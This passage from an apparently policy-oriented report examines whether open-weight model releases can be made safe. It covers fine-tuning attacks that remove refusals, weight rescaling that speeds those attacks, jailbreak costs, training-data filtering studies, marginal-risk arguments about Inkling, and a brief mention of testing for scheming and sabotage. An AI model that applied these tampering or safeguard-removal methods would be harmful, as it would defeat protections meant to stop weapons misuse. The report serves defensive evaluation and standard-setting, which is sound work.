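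Their counterexample is a model with a single weight, a. The input x is either 1 or −1, the right answer is always the same as the input, and the model's output is a × x. The developer releases the model with a = 0. It always outputs 0, which carries no information about the right answer. The attacker's loss, which measures how wrong the model is, is:

½ × (a − 1)²

The slope of this curve is −1 at a = 0, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model then gets every answer right. The model contained no information about the answers at release, but the attacker needed only one step because the input already supplied everything the model had to learn from. A language model may be in a similar position if it has never learned a dangerous procedure but knows the science around it.

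The speed of an attack also depends on how the model's weights are scaled. In the kind of network behind most language models, someone can multiply one group of weights by a number α and divide another by α without changing the model's answers or the information it contains. Under plain gradient descent, the simplest training method, this has the same effect as dividing the first group's step size by α² and multiplying the second's by α². If α is 8, the step sizes change 64-fold.

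Rosati and colleagues tried this on a small language model after removing a skill from it. With α = 32, the attacker recovered the skill in 25 steps instead of 280, although they ran this comparison only once. They found a similar but less complete effect in a model whose developers had filtered dangerous biology out of its training data.

The proof assumes that the attacker fine-tunes by a specified method and succeeds when the loss falls below a set level. Rosati and colleagues count only training steps, leaving out the small amount of work needed to rescale the weights. When they apply the argument to filtered data, zero information means that the weights contain no information about the particular documents left out, though the model may still contain a lot of information about the subject. Under these assumptions, the proof shows that removing information does not by itself guarantee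 tamper resistance. Removing information may still slow an attacker down, as Rosati and colleagues acknowledge, but a developer would have to show this by some other argument or by testing.

### Tamper resistance as a condition for release

If a standard allowed a developer to publish a model's weights only when its worst TamperBench score stayed below 0.5, all 21 models and the two larger ones would fail. The condition would amount to a ban on open release, including for a 0.6-billion-parameter model that could do little harm even without safeguards.

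A standard can avoid banning every open-weight release by requiring tamper resistance only above a capability threshold. Testers would first remove the model's refusals and measure what it can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the result is below the threshold, the developer can publish the weights without proving that the safeguards would last, because removing them would give an attacker little of the capability the standard is meant to restrict.

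For models above the capability threshold, the tampering condition would still ban open release until a defence holds up under outside testing, so for now the threshold alone decides every case. Supporters could answer that the condition would let a developer who invented a lasting safeguard publish, whereas a plain limit on capability never would. That could encourage useful research, but it could also encourage developers to build safeguards that pass the test but resist few other attacks. If the people writing a standard want to forbid open release above the threshold, they should say so.

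Refusal scores also don't measure danger. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, and a wrong answer can be both. After tampering, Llama models trained to follow instructions refused about as often as the versions without that training but scored higher, apparently because they wrote better answers. The 10% rule doesn't solve this problem, because a weak model only has to remain as capable as it was before the attack.

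The safety-gap measure from Dombrowski and colleagues partly fixes this because it also accounts for accuracy. A better test would give the tampered model the dangerous tasks themselves, or the closest safe substitutes, and count how many it completes. TamperBench's software already includes biology and coding tests that could be a start, although Hossain and colleagues relied on MMLU-Pro for their main results.

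Measuring danger directly also addresses the complaint that a harmless model can fail. A small model that writes confident nonsense about explosives would score high on harmfulness but low on the tasks, so its developer could publish it. A standard should not try to spare such models by looking only at how much tampering raises the harmfulness score, because a developer could keep the rise small by adding hardly any safeguards in the first place. Mistral-7B-Instruct's score rose by only 0.26, to 0.90, because it was already 0.64 before any attack.

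The choice of attacks, scoring method and grader can also change the result. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) tested models every 100 steps during 500-step attacks, multiplied safety by general ability at each point, and combined the products into one score. TAR came last of 11 models, behind several with no added defence, because it had lost so much general ability. TamperBench, which uses the worst harmfulness score, found a modest benefit from TAR. A defence called CRL and the undefended model both averaged 0.85 against malicious attacks with TamperBench's main grader, but 0.70 and 0.76 with another grader.

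Neither benchmark covers everything an attacker might do. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run their own copy of the model can instead manipulate its prompts or internal activity, which takes fewer resources.

This objection weakens a pass much more than a fail. TamperBench reports the worst score from any attack, so adding an attack can make that score worse but never better. As long as the grader and the rule on ability stay the same, a model that fails today will also fail a broader test. A model that passes has only withstood the attacks tried. A standard can therefore rely on failures but should require more before accepting a pass. Outside testers should be able to study the defence and design attacks against it, including some that the developer has not seen. This testing has to happen before release,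 because the developer cannot recall the weights if someone later discovers a new attack.

Developers of open-weight models could also object that closed models face no comparable requirement. A rule about fine-tuning published weights would never apply to an ordinary API, however easily its users could defeat the safeguards. The fair equivalent is a jailbreak test with the same budget. If a standard blocks an open-weight model because an attacker can remove its refusals for $50, it should not approve an API that can be jailbroken for $58, like the weakest one FAR.AI tested. The closed model's developer can correct a failure more easily, by improving its filters and applying again, or by fixing a new jailbreak after release.

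The comparison is easier if testers report how much effort an attack takes instead of a pass or a fail. Qi and colleagues point to the ratings for safes, where TL-15 means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. For an open-weight model, testers could plot harmfulness and general ability against the length of the attacker's training, alongside the results for an undefended model under the same attack, as *A Few Steps Further* recommends. If the undefended model becomes harmful after $3 of computing time and the defended one after $30, the defence adds $27 to the attacker's costs.

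The curve should measure money and expert time as well as training steps. According to Casper and colleagues, even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, but they say it is unclear how much of one.

A fifteen-minute rating is also more useful for a safe than for a model. A guard may arrive in that time, but nobody interrupts someone retraining a downloaded copy. Once one person succeeds, they can publish the altered weights for everyone else to use for free. For severe harms, the standard should compare the effort required for tampering to what a determined group would spend, and an extra $27 would make no difference to such a group.

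Even modest resistance can help when users weaken a model by accident or when someone else controls the training. CRL lowered average harmfulness after fine-tuning on harmless data from 0.35 to 0.26, which could help a company that customises a model without meaning to weaken it. A provider of a fine-tuning service can limit the number of training steps and inspect the data, so a defence that withstands only a short, diluted attack may still add useful protection. A standard could reasonably set a minimum level of resistance for such services. For open weights, it could require developers to publish the effort curve but base the release decision on what the model can do after tampering.

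## Deep Ignorance: keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The defences in TamperBench try to suppress something a model has already learned. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. This could protect both open and closed models, since neither a jailbreak nor a stolen copy of the weights can reveal knowledge the model doesn't have. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea by training several models from scratch. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute or EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group.

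### How the filter worked

The researchers wanted a model that knew little about biological threats but was otherwise normal. They used another model, Llama 3.3 70B, to pick out key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, then searched the training data for those terms with a simple program. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and went straight into the training set. The rest could go to a second stage, where a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents judged whether each was really about the subject. Because the classifier read only the flagged documents, it used 0.83% as much computing power as training the model.

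In practice, the filtering relied mostly on keywords. The "strong" filter discarded every document flagged by keywords, which removed 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a final phase of higher-quality and more specialised text. The "weak" filter used the classifier only in the final phase, where it reduced the share removed to 5%. The classifier therefore rated as acceptable almost half of the flagged documents in that phase, all of which the strong filter had discarded.

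Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. One trained on the unfiltered data, so the researchers could compare models that differed in little except the filtering.

### What the filtered models withstood

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. Models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on this version. The researchers found no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

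Before any tampering, filtering did about as well as circuit breaking, a defence added after training that scrambles a model's internal activity on a harmful subject. Filtering held up better under fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted about 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the forbidden subject, whereas earlier defences usually fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but gave the filtered models no knowledge of biological threats.

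The 10,000 steps are the length of the longest attack, not a measured breaking point. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be a larger obstacle than computing costs, and note that WMDP's developers spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. But that sum also paid for writing the questions, and an attacker who only needs published papers might spend far less.

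### What a filtered model can still do

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

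How much this matters depends on the attacker. Someone who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. But a novice may not understand the paper, and could still use a model that explains it and applies it to the task. The developer of a closed model can restrict what the model's search tool retrieves and give only vetted users access to sensitive databases, but anyone can connect a downloaded model to any search engine or collection of papers.

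Filtering also seems to work only for keeping knowledge out of a model. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to jailbreak than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs few specific facts to be rude or to comply with a harmful request, while technical knowledge comes from a small share of documents that a filter can find.

Cybersecurity is harder to filter than biology because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and both need to program well. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, but this only modestly lowered the model's score on the company's own hacking test. A filter broad enough to lower the score further might have to remove a lot of ordinary programming material.

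### Why gpt-oss gave a different answer

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but after fine-tuning, the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose data had not been filtered in the same way. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the two teams' experiments were different.

The most obvious difference is how much data each team removed. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. A model trained on half the papers in a field will still learn most of what those papers have in common. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, removed every document that contained enough suspicious terms.

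gpt-oss is also far larger than the models in *Deep Ignorance* and had extensive training in reasoning, so it may be able to work out things it never read. OpenAI tested laboratory troubleshooting and let the model search the web, which can supply missing facts, while *Deep Ignorance* mostly tested whether a model could recall facts by itself.

Outsiders can't tell which of these differences mattered most. Casper and colleagues complain that developers' reports often omit how much data they filtered and how much computing power the filtering used. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, said companies avoid revealing such details because of competition and copyright risks.

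Anthropic published an experiment with its own models, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. Guessing would give 25%, so the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, and filtering reduced that margin by a third. The team did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost accuracy.

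The same experiment shows why a classifier's good test results are weak evidence that it will filter training data well. A large model prompted to spot harmful text did best on documents the team had generated for testing. But when the team added it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained with no filter.

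### Larger tests and failures

Several later studies used stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, because small models know too little about weapons for a filter to make a measurable difference. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medicine out of models while leaving biology in. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases. Removing words and phrases left their largest model predicting medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents left it equivalent to an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30.

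In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also filtered out medicine. Every 50 training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences instead of text and help scientists design new proteins. Developers usually publish these models' weights, and some have left out viral data as a safeguard.

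| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, hazardous biology | 6.9 billion | Resisted up to 305 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford, medicine | 1.8 billion | Took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as unlearning when they removed documents, 13 times when they removed words and phrases |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine | 1 billion | Undone by 0.1 million tokens, or 2.1 million with the extra suppression |
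| Maiwald and colleagues, viral proteins | 3 billion | Undone for less than $80 |

The two studies behind the figures of 305 million and 0.1 million tokens measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the filter as undone once the model could predict the text of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model that had no extra training on such papers. A model can make some progress toward that by learning how medical papers are written. O'Brien and colleagues instead tested whether their models could answer questions.

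Maiwald and colleagues' protein result is harder to dismiss, because the training data an attacker needs is mostly public and fine-tuning on it restored nearly all the lost performance. Even fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of harmless, non-viral proteins closed 63% of the original gap on one benchmark and 33% on another. This suggests that O'Brien and colleagues' test with Wikipedia text was too easy, and that testers should also try harmless data from neighbouring fields. However, Maiwald and colleagues measured skill with viral proteins in general, not the ability to design a dangerous virus.

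In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues retested the *Deep Ignorance* models. They fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps, then repeated the attack after rescaling some of the weights in a way that leaves a model's answers unchanged. Without rescaling, the unfiltered model reached 60% on held-out questions and the filtered one reached 45%. Rescaling raised the filtered model's score to 54%, and rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction lowered its score to 43%.

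Rosati and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that the filtered models' resistance was an artefact of how their weights were scaled. A gap of six points remained after the filtered model had been rescaled, although three runs of each attack are too few to measure it well. The attack was also about a thirtieth as long as the original and used plain gradient descent, and rescaling may have a different effect under other training methods. The retest does show that a developer can't establish resistance with a single attack set-up.

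None of these models is close in size to the leading ones, so it matters how the effects of filtering change with scale. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as size increased. Rathi and Radford found the same, as did Maiwald and colleagues. The studies disagree about whether the filtered knowledge is harder to restore in larger models. It became harder with size for protein models, but Glarou and Jaggi needed slightly fewer tokens to restore it in their largest filtered model than in their smallest. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

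Filtering also weakens a model's harmless knowledge. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering medicine out of the training data worsened performance on biology questions about a third as much as on medical ones, measured by how low a probability the model assigned to the right answers.

Roland and colleagues offer a way to keep the knowledge available to people who need it. They add small modules to the model and direct much of what it learns about a sensitive subject, such as virology, into one of them. Deleting that module leaves a model much like one trained on filtered data. With a single training run, a developer could publish that version and offer the complete model to vetted scientists through an API. They included cybersecurity, but they measured how well the models predicted research papers on the subject, not whether the models could hack. Their fine-tuning attack used only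 about 0.5 million tokens.

### What would earn credit under a standard

A developer should get credit for filtering its training data only if the model stays below the capability threshold after a serious attempt to give it the missing knowledge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot all reported filtering their data, and the effects ranged from no detectable change to a modest reduction.

That attempt has to go further than OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss. Malicious fine-tuning mostly brings out knowledge an ordinary model already has, but an attacker can also use it to teach a filtered model what the developer removed from the training data. The developer still has the removed documents, so it can fine-tune the model on them to measure how much ability they restore. Testers should also combine fine-tuning with web access and relevant papers, since that combination defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*.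 They should vary the training method and the scaling of the weights, continue until the ability returns or the attacker budget runs out, and report the cost of collecting data separately from the cost of computing.

To show that filtering caused a low score, the developer needs an unfiltered model for comparison. Training a second leading model would be far too expensive, but the developer could train filtered and unfiltered pairs of smaller models at several sizes to see whether the effect grows or shrinks with size. The tests should include tasks like those the standard is meant to prevent, because a model that fails a quiz on virology may still be able to help in a laboratory. The developer should present separate evidence for each field, since success in filtering biology is little evidence that filtering works for hacking. If the developer doesn't want competitors to see the details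 of its filter, it could show them to an outside tester in confidence.

The same evidence would work for a closed model, but the relevant result for ordinary API customers is how much the model can do with documents and search. The decision on an open-weight model has to rest on the fine-tuning result. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, says filtering alone is not enough for open-weight safety and worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution.

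## Inkling: judging a release by the risk it adds

Developers filter training data and harden models to make published weights less dangerous. They can also argue that a model's dangerous abilities matter little if people can already get the same abilities elsewhere. Thinking Machines relied mainly on this argument when it published the weights of Inkling on July 15, 2026.

Inkling accepts text, images and audio, and has 975 billion parameters. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), even the compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, far more than a home computer has. Customers can also fine-tune the model through the company's hosted service, Tinker.

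### What Thinking Machines tested

Thinking Machines began with internal tests. Some covered hacking and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and measured both the model's knowledge and its ability to apply it in realistic settings. Others covered direct requests for harmful content, misuse of the model as an agent with tools, and harmful prompts in 17 languages, each paired with a similar-looking harmless prompt. The company reports that Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small performed in line with other open-weight models.

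Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for ways to make the model break its developer's rules. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, such as those about suicide and eating disorders. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. Only FAR.AI tested for weapons and hacking risks, the harms that most release thresholds cover.

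The company ran a fine-tuning study to bring out the model's worst-case abilities, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. It also used versions of Inkling with refusals suppressed to estimate what the model could do without safeguards.

Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models pose. The company considers it "important but not sufficient" to find that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous abilities, because a model can make a harmful ability easier to use without being more capable than its rivals. It therefore also considered Inkling's handling of images and audio, and how easily people could obtain and customise the model. For example, a novice might photograph a failed experiment and ask what went wrong, which a text-only model would not allow.

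Inkling's published scores support the claim that it was not ahead of its rivals. The model card compares it with up to five other open-weight models on each of 18 benchmarks of general ability, and at least one of those models outscored it each time. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%.

However, general ability is only a rough guide to dangerous ability, and the model card contains no scores from tests of weapons knowledge or hacking. It also does not define "material", so readers cannot tell how large an increase in risk the company would have accepted. The only other model with audio scores is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is closed, so the card has no open-weight baseline for one of Inkling's more unusual features. Thinking Machines published its fuller account of the tests on July 31, too late for any criticism to affect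 the release.

### The six steps of a marginal-risk assessment

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the reasoning behind this kind of decision in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define marginal risk as the additional risk to society from open-weight models, compared with older technology, closed models or another reference point. They wanted researchers to stop treating a model's dangerous output as proof of added danger. For example, people can get accurate information about a pathogen from the internet as well as from a language model.

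Their framework has six steps. They tried it on two kinds of misuse: automatically finding software flaws and altering pictures of real people to make nonconsensual sexual images.

| Step | Finding software flaws | Sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who is behind it | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
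| 2. Describe the existing risk without open-weight models | Attackers already use automated search tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping programs |
| 3. Describe existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Online platforms take down known images |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Many real cases, since fine-tuned models make the task easy for non-experts |
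| 5. Judge how easily society can defend itself | Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws | Many models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders must keep better access to good tools, and use them | People will keep misusing released models even if later ones have strong safeguards |
| Marginal risk in 2024 | Low | Considerable |

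The conclusion about software flaws is out of date. Open-weight models have since completed entire simulated attacks on company networks, so anyone repeating the assessment now would have much stronger evidence at the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues expected such changes and recommended the framework partly to track them.

They also used it to check seven earlier studies of misuse, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. Thinking Machines' model card has a similar gap at the second step, because it compares Inkling with existing open-weight models without estimating how much risk those models pose. If they are already dangerous, a new model could be dangerous too, even if it adds no further risk.

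Kapoor and colleagues did not intend the framework to settle release decisions by itself. It has no method for weighing the benefits of a release against the added risk, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

Marginal risk is the difference between what someone can do with a model and what they could do otherwise, so a developer can change the result by choosing a different baseline, without changing the model. Suppose a novice can complete 40 out of 100 dangerous tasks using a new open-weight model with its refusals removed. Suppose also that a standard forbids the release if the model adds more than five tasks to what the novice could do otherwise.

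| What the novice would otherwise use | Tasks completed | Tasks the new model adds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 10 | 30 | Fails |
| The best existing open-weight model, refusals removed | 38 | 2 | Passes |
| A closed model whose filters work | 15 | 25 | Fails |
| A closed model with a cheap jailbreak | 60 | 0 | Passes |

Studies of whether AI helps novices in biology usually compare it with internet searches, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. This comparison measures how much AI has added in total. Thinking Machines instead compared Inkling with existing open-weight models, which is a better way to estimate what withholding this one model would change. A developer misuses the second comparison when it cites the small increase found there to suggest that the large increase found by the first is acceptable.

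The two closed baselines show why testers have to check how well a closed model's safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are inherently safer. But weak safeguards on an API are a poor reason to publish weights, because the API's developer can soon fix them and the published weights will still be available. Testers should therefore use a closed model as the baseline only if attackers are likely to keep the same access to it for a long time.

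The date of the comparison also matters, because open-weight models improve quickly and are only a few months behind the best closed ones. If Thinking Machines had waited two weeks, it could have compared Inkling with Kimi K3, a stronger baseline for hacking, and Inkling would have appeared to add less risk.

### How small additions accumulate

The main objection to marginal risk is that a series of small increases can add up to a large one. If each release raises the risk by a fraction g above the level left by the previous release, the risk after n releases is:

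starting risk × (1 + g)^n

With g = 0.03, one release adds 3%, five add about 16% and ten add about 34%. The risk doubles by the 24th release. A standard that allowed any release adding less than 5% would approve all of them, though it would probably reject a single model that added 34%.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could make overall risk grow exponentially, and calls the practice "a slippery slope" for open-weight releases in particular. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the same problem a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises without anyone noticing.

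Percentages can also hide how serious an increase is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Ten releases that each raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by 3% would bring it from 1% to 1.34%, but they would add very little to a chance that started at one in a million.

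The calculation assumes that each new model gives attackers something better than they already have. A model that only matches the best one available does not improve the attacker's best option. Inkling seems to have been such a release, at least in general ability, so ten releases like it would not add 34%. They could still add some risk if one ran on cheaper hardware, another handled audio, and a third was easier to fine-tune.

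It also assumes that defences do not improve. If defenders cut the risk by 3% after each release, the total after ten releases is about 1% lower than at the start. Such cuts are more plausible for hacking than for biology. Thinking Machines argues that, as defences improve, a model too risky to publish today may become safe to publish later. In August 2026 it offered researchers grants of up to $50,000 in credits for its fine-tuning service, partly for work on making open-weight models safer to release (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*).

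Measurement error makes the objection stronger. A model that solves half the tasks on a 100-task test has a margin of error of about ten points in either direction. Testers could not detect a 3% improvement, from 50 tasks to 51.5, so they could honestly report for ten releases in a row that each new model was in line with its predecessor.

### Fixed baselines and absolute ceilings

A standard can prevent this drift by keeping the baseline fixed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates what the risk would be without any language models, using historical rates, past incidents and expert advice, and then measures every increase from that estimate. Suppose a standard limits the total increase since a fixed date to 10%, and each release raises the existing risk by 3%. The first three releases pass because they bring the total increase to 9.3%, but the fourth fails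 because it would bring the total to 12.6%.

The developer of the fourth model can reasonably complain that blocking it prevents only the last small increase in risk, since the third model's weights are already public. If developers elsewhere ignore the limit, attackers will soon have an equally capable model anyway, and the public will have lost the benefits of the blocked one. A fixed baseline works best when most developers of comparable models follow it.

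An absolute ceiling limits total risk rather than the risk a release adds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives the example of British nuclear power, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Nuclear engineers can estimate such figures from long experience with pumps, valves and reactors. AI developers have no comparable record for attacks that use their models, so a numerical ceiling would depend heavily on expert guesses.

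A ceiling for each model would not solve the accumulation problem either. If a hundred plants each carry a risk of 1 in a million, their combined risk is about 1 in 10,000, and the same is true of models whose risks are independent. To limit the total, somebody would have to set a ceiling for all models together and decide how to divide it among developers. Allocating it first come, first served would reward developers for rushing.

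A capability threshold is a cruder form of ceiling, but it is easier to use because testers can check whether a model does a specified dangerous task without knowing how often someone will attempt it. If the threshold is fixed, a developer cannot pass by showing that a rival has already crossed it. Below the threshold, measuring marginal risk can still reveal a new feature that deserves closer testing.

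### When closed developers point to their rivals

Closed developers also use the argument, mainly to decide how strong their safeguards should be. OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

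OpenAI made this change in April 2025 and was still using the framework in 2026. In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* described it as "the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI applied it to Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines this clause with a fixed baseline. For the High threshold in biology, it measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. A rival's release therefore cannot change whether a model counts as High, but it can change which safeguards OpenAI requires for that model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that this makes OpenAI's tolerance for risk depend on other companies, and argues that OpenAI should set it in advance.

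OpenAI's condition about overall risk has the same weakness as a standard that allows any release adding less than 5%. Each adjustment could look too small to matter, but several in a row could leave safeguards much weaker. The promise to announce adjustments helps, because outsiders could track their combined effect.

Anthropic made a broader change to its policy. It had originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. In February 2026, it replaced this commitment with plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest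 protections would set the pace.

Anthropic still expects to keep its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever other companies do. For much more capable models, such as ones that could replace its entire research staff, its firmest promises depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay a model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it can too. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

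The policy also requires regular reports on the overall risk from the company's models. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these reports should state when a model poses a serious risk in absolute terms even though it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. Inkling's model card would have been more informative with a similar statement.

Under these rules, an open-weight model with dangerous abilities could count as a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so its release might lead OpenAI to relax its own safeguards. The next open-weight developer could then compare its model with a less protected closed one and find that it adds little risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns of companies acting recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to do so.

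A closed developer can restore its safeguards if the rival improves or the comparison turns out to be wrong. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this once it publishes the weights, so it should have to meet a higher standard of proof when it argues that a release adds little risk. It could fine-tune the rival models as thoroughly as its own, which OpenAI lacked the capacity to do for gpt-oss. It could also publish the increase in risk since a fixed date alongside the increase over the latest release.

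## The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework: lower thresholds for open weights

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse et al., November 2026) proposes assessing open and closed models by the same process, but with a lower capability threshold for open models to account for the effects of publishing weights. Five of its eight contributors work for Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance social enterprise, and three work for Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Z.ai, which publishes some of the most capable open-weight models, has therefore endorsed stricter limits for open models than for closed ones.

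The framework adapts an earlier one that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab for all advanced models. Many steps in the earlier version depend on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor users or withdraw a model. The new version covers only open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach those of the best models. It leaves out the risk of people losing control of AI systems, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk.

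Few developers of open-weight models test them in ways suited to open release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one was evaluated using all four approaches the paper recommends, and most were evaluated using none.

### Four factors and four types of attacker

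The framework keeps the limits of the earlier version. Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines are early warnings that a model needs more protection. Developers weigh four factors to decide how far below these limits an open release should stay.

| Factor | What it covers | What publishing the weights changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, and under what rules and oversight | Anyone can run it in any setting, with no central control |
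| Threat source | The people or faults that could cause harm | More people can alter the model, and their changes can introduce new faults |
| Enabling capability | The abilities that make a particular harm possible | Attackers can bring out or add abilities by fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand harm and recover | Defenders get the model too |

A release crosses the threshold when the environment, the threat sources and the model's abilities together create more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want developers to make one overall judgment, so they give no formula and set no cutoff for each factor. The same model could be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in three years, for example if every DNA supplier had begun screening orders by then.

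This is sensible in principle but hard to apply to published weights. The framework refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", but the weights become available in every country at once. A developer in a country with strong defences would also have to consider countries with weak ones, especially for a harm such as a pandemic, which would spread across borders.

The framework divides attackers into four types. Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single server with public methods. Professional teams can retrain all the weights and build agent programs around the model. Well-resourced actors have money, data, expertise and computing power comparable to the developer's.

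The company behind an API can try to keep some of these people out, but a published model is available to all of them. Once a professional team has removed a model's refusals and uploaded the result, a novice only has to download it. A test that gives novices the original model will therefore underestimate what they can do a few weeks later.

### Green, yellow and red zones

After weighing the risks, the developer puts the model in one of three zones.

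| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions that others may strip of safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation, and follow what happens |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra safeguards | Release in stages, limit access to vetted researchers or particular uses, or offer an API while deciding about the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and assess the model again |

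For a closed model in the yellow zone, the earlier framework relies on identity checks, filters on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how customers use the model. These safeguards work only when users reach the model through the developer, so they don't apply to anyone who runs a downloaded copy.

Some of the work then passes to the websites that host models, which can check who downloads them and remove dangerous versions, but this is a weak substitute. Casper and colleagues write that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to identify models that break their rules, and that tampering tests are especially expensive to run on thousands of models. Developers can also put a hidden mark in the weights to help trace altered copies, but people can remove it with some effort, and tracing mostly helps after an incident.

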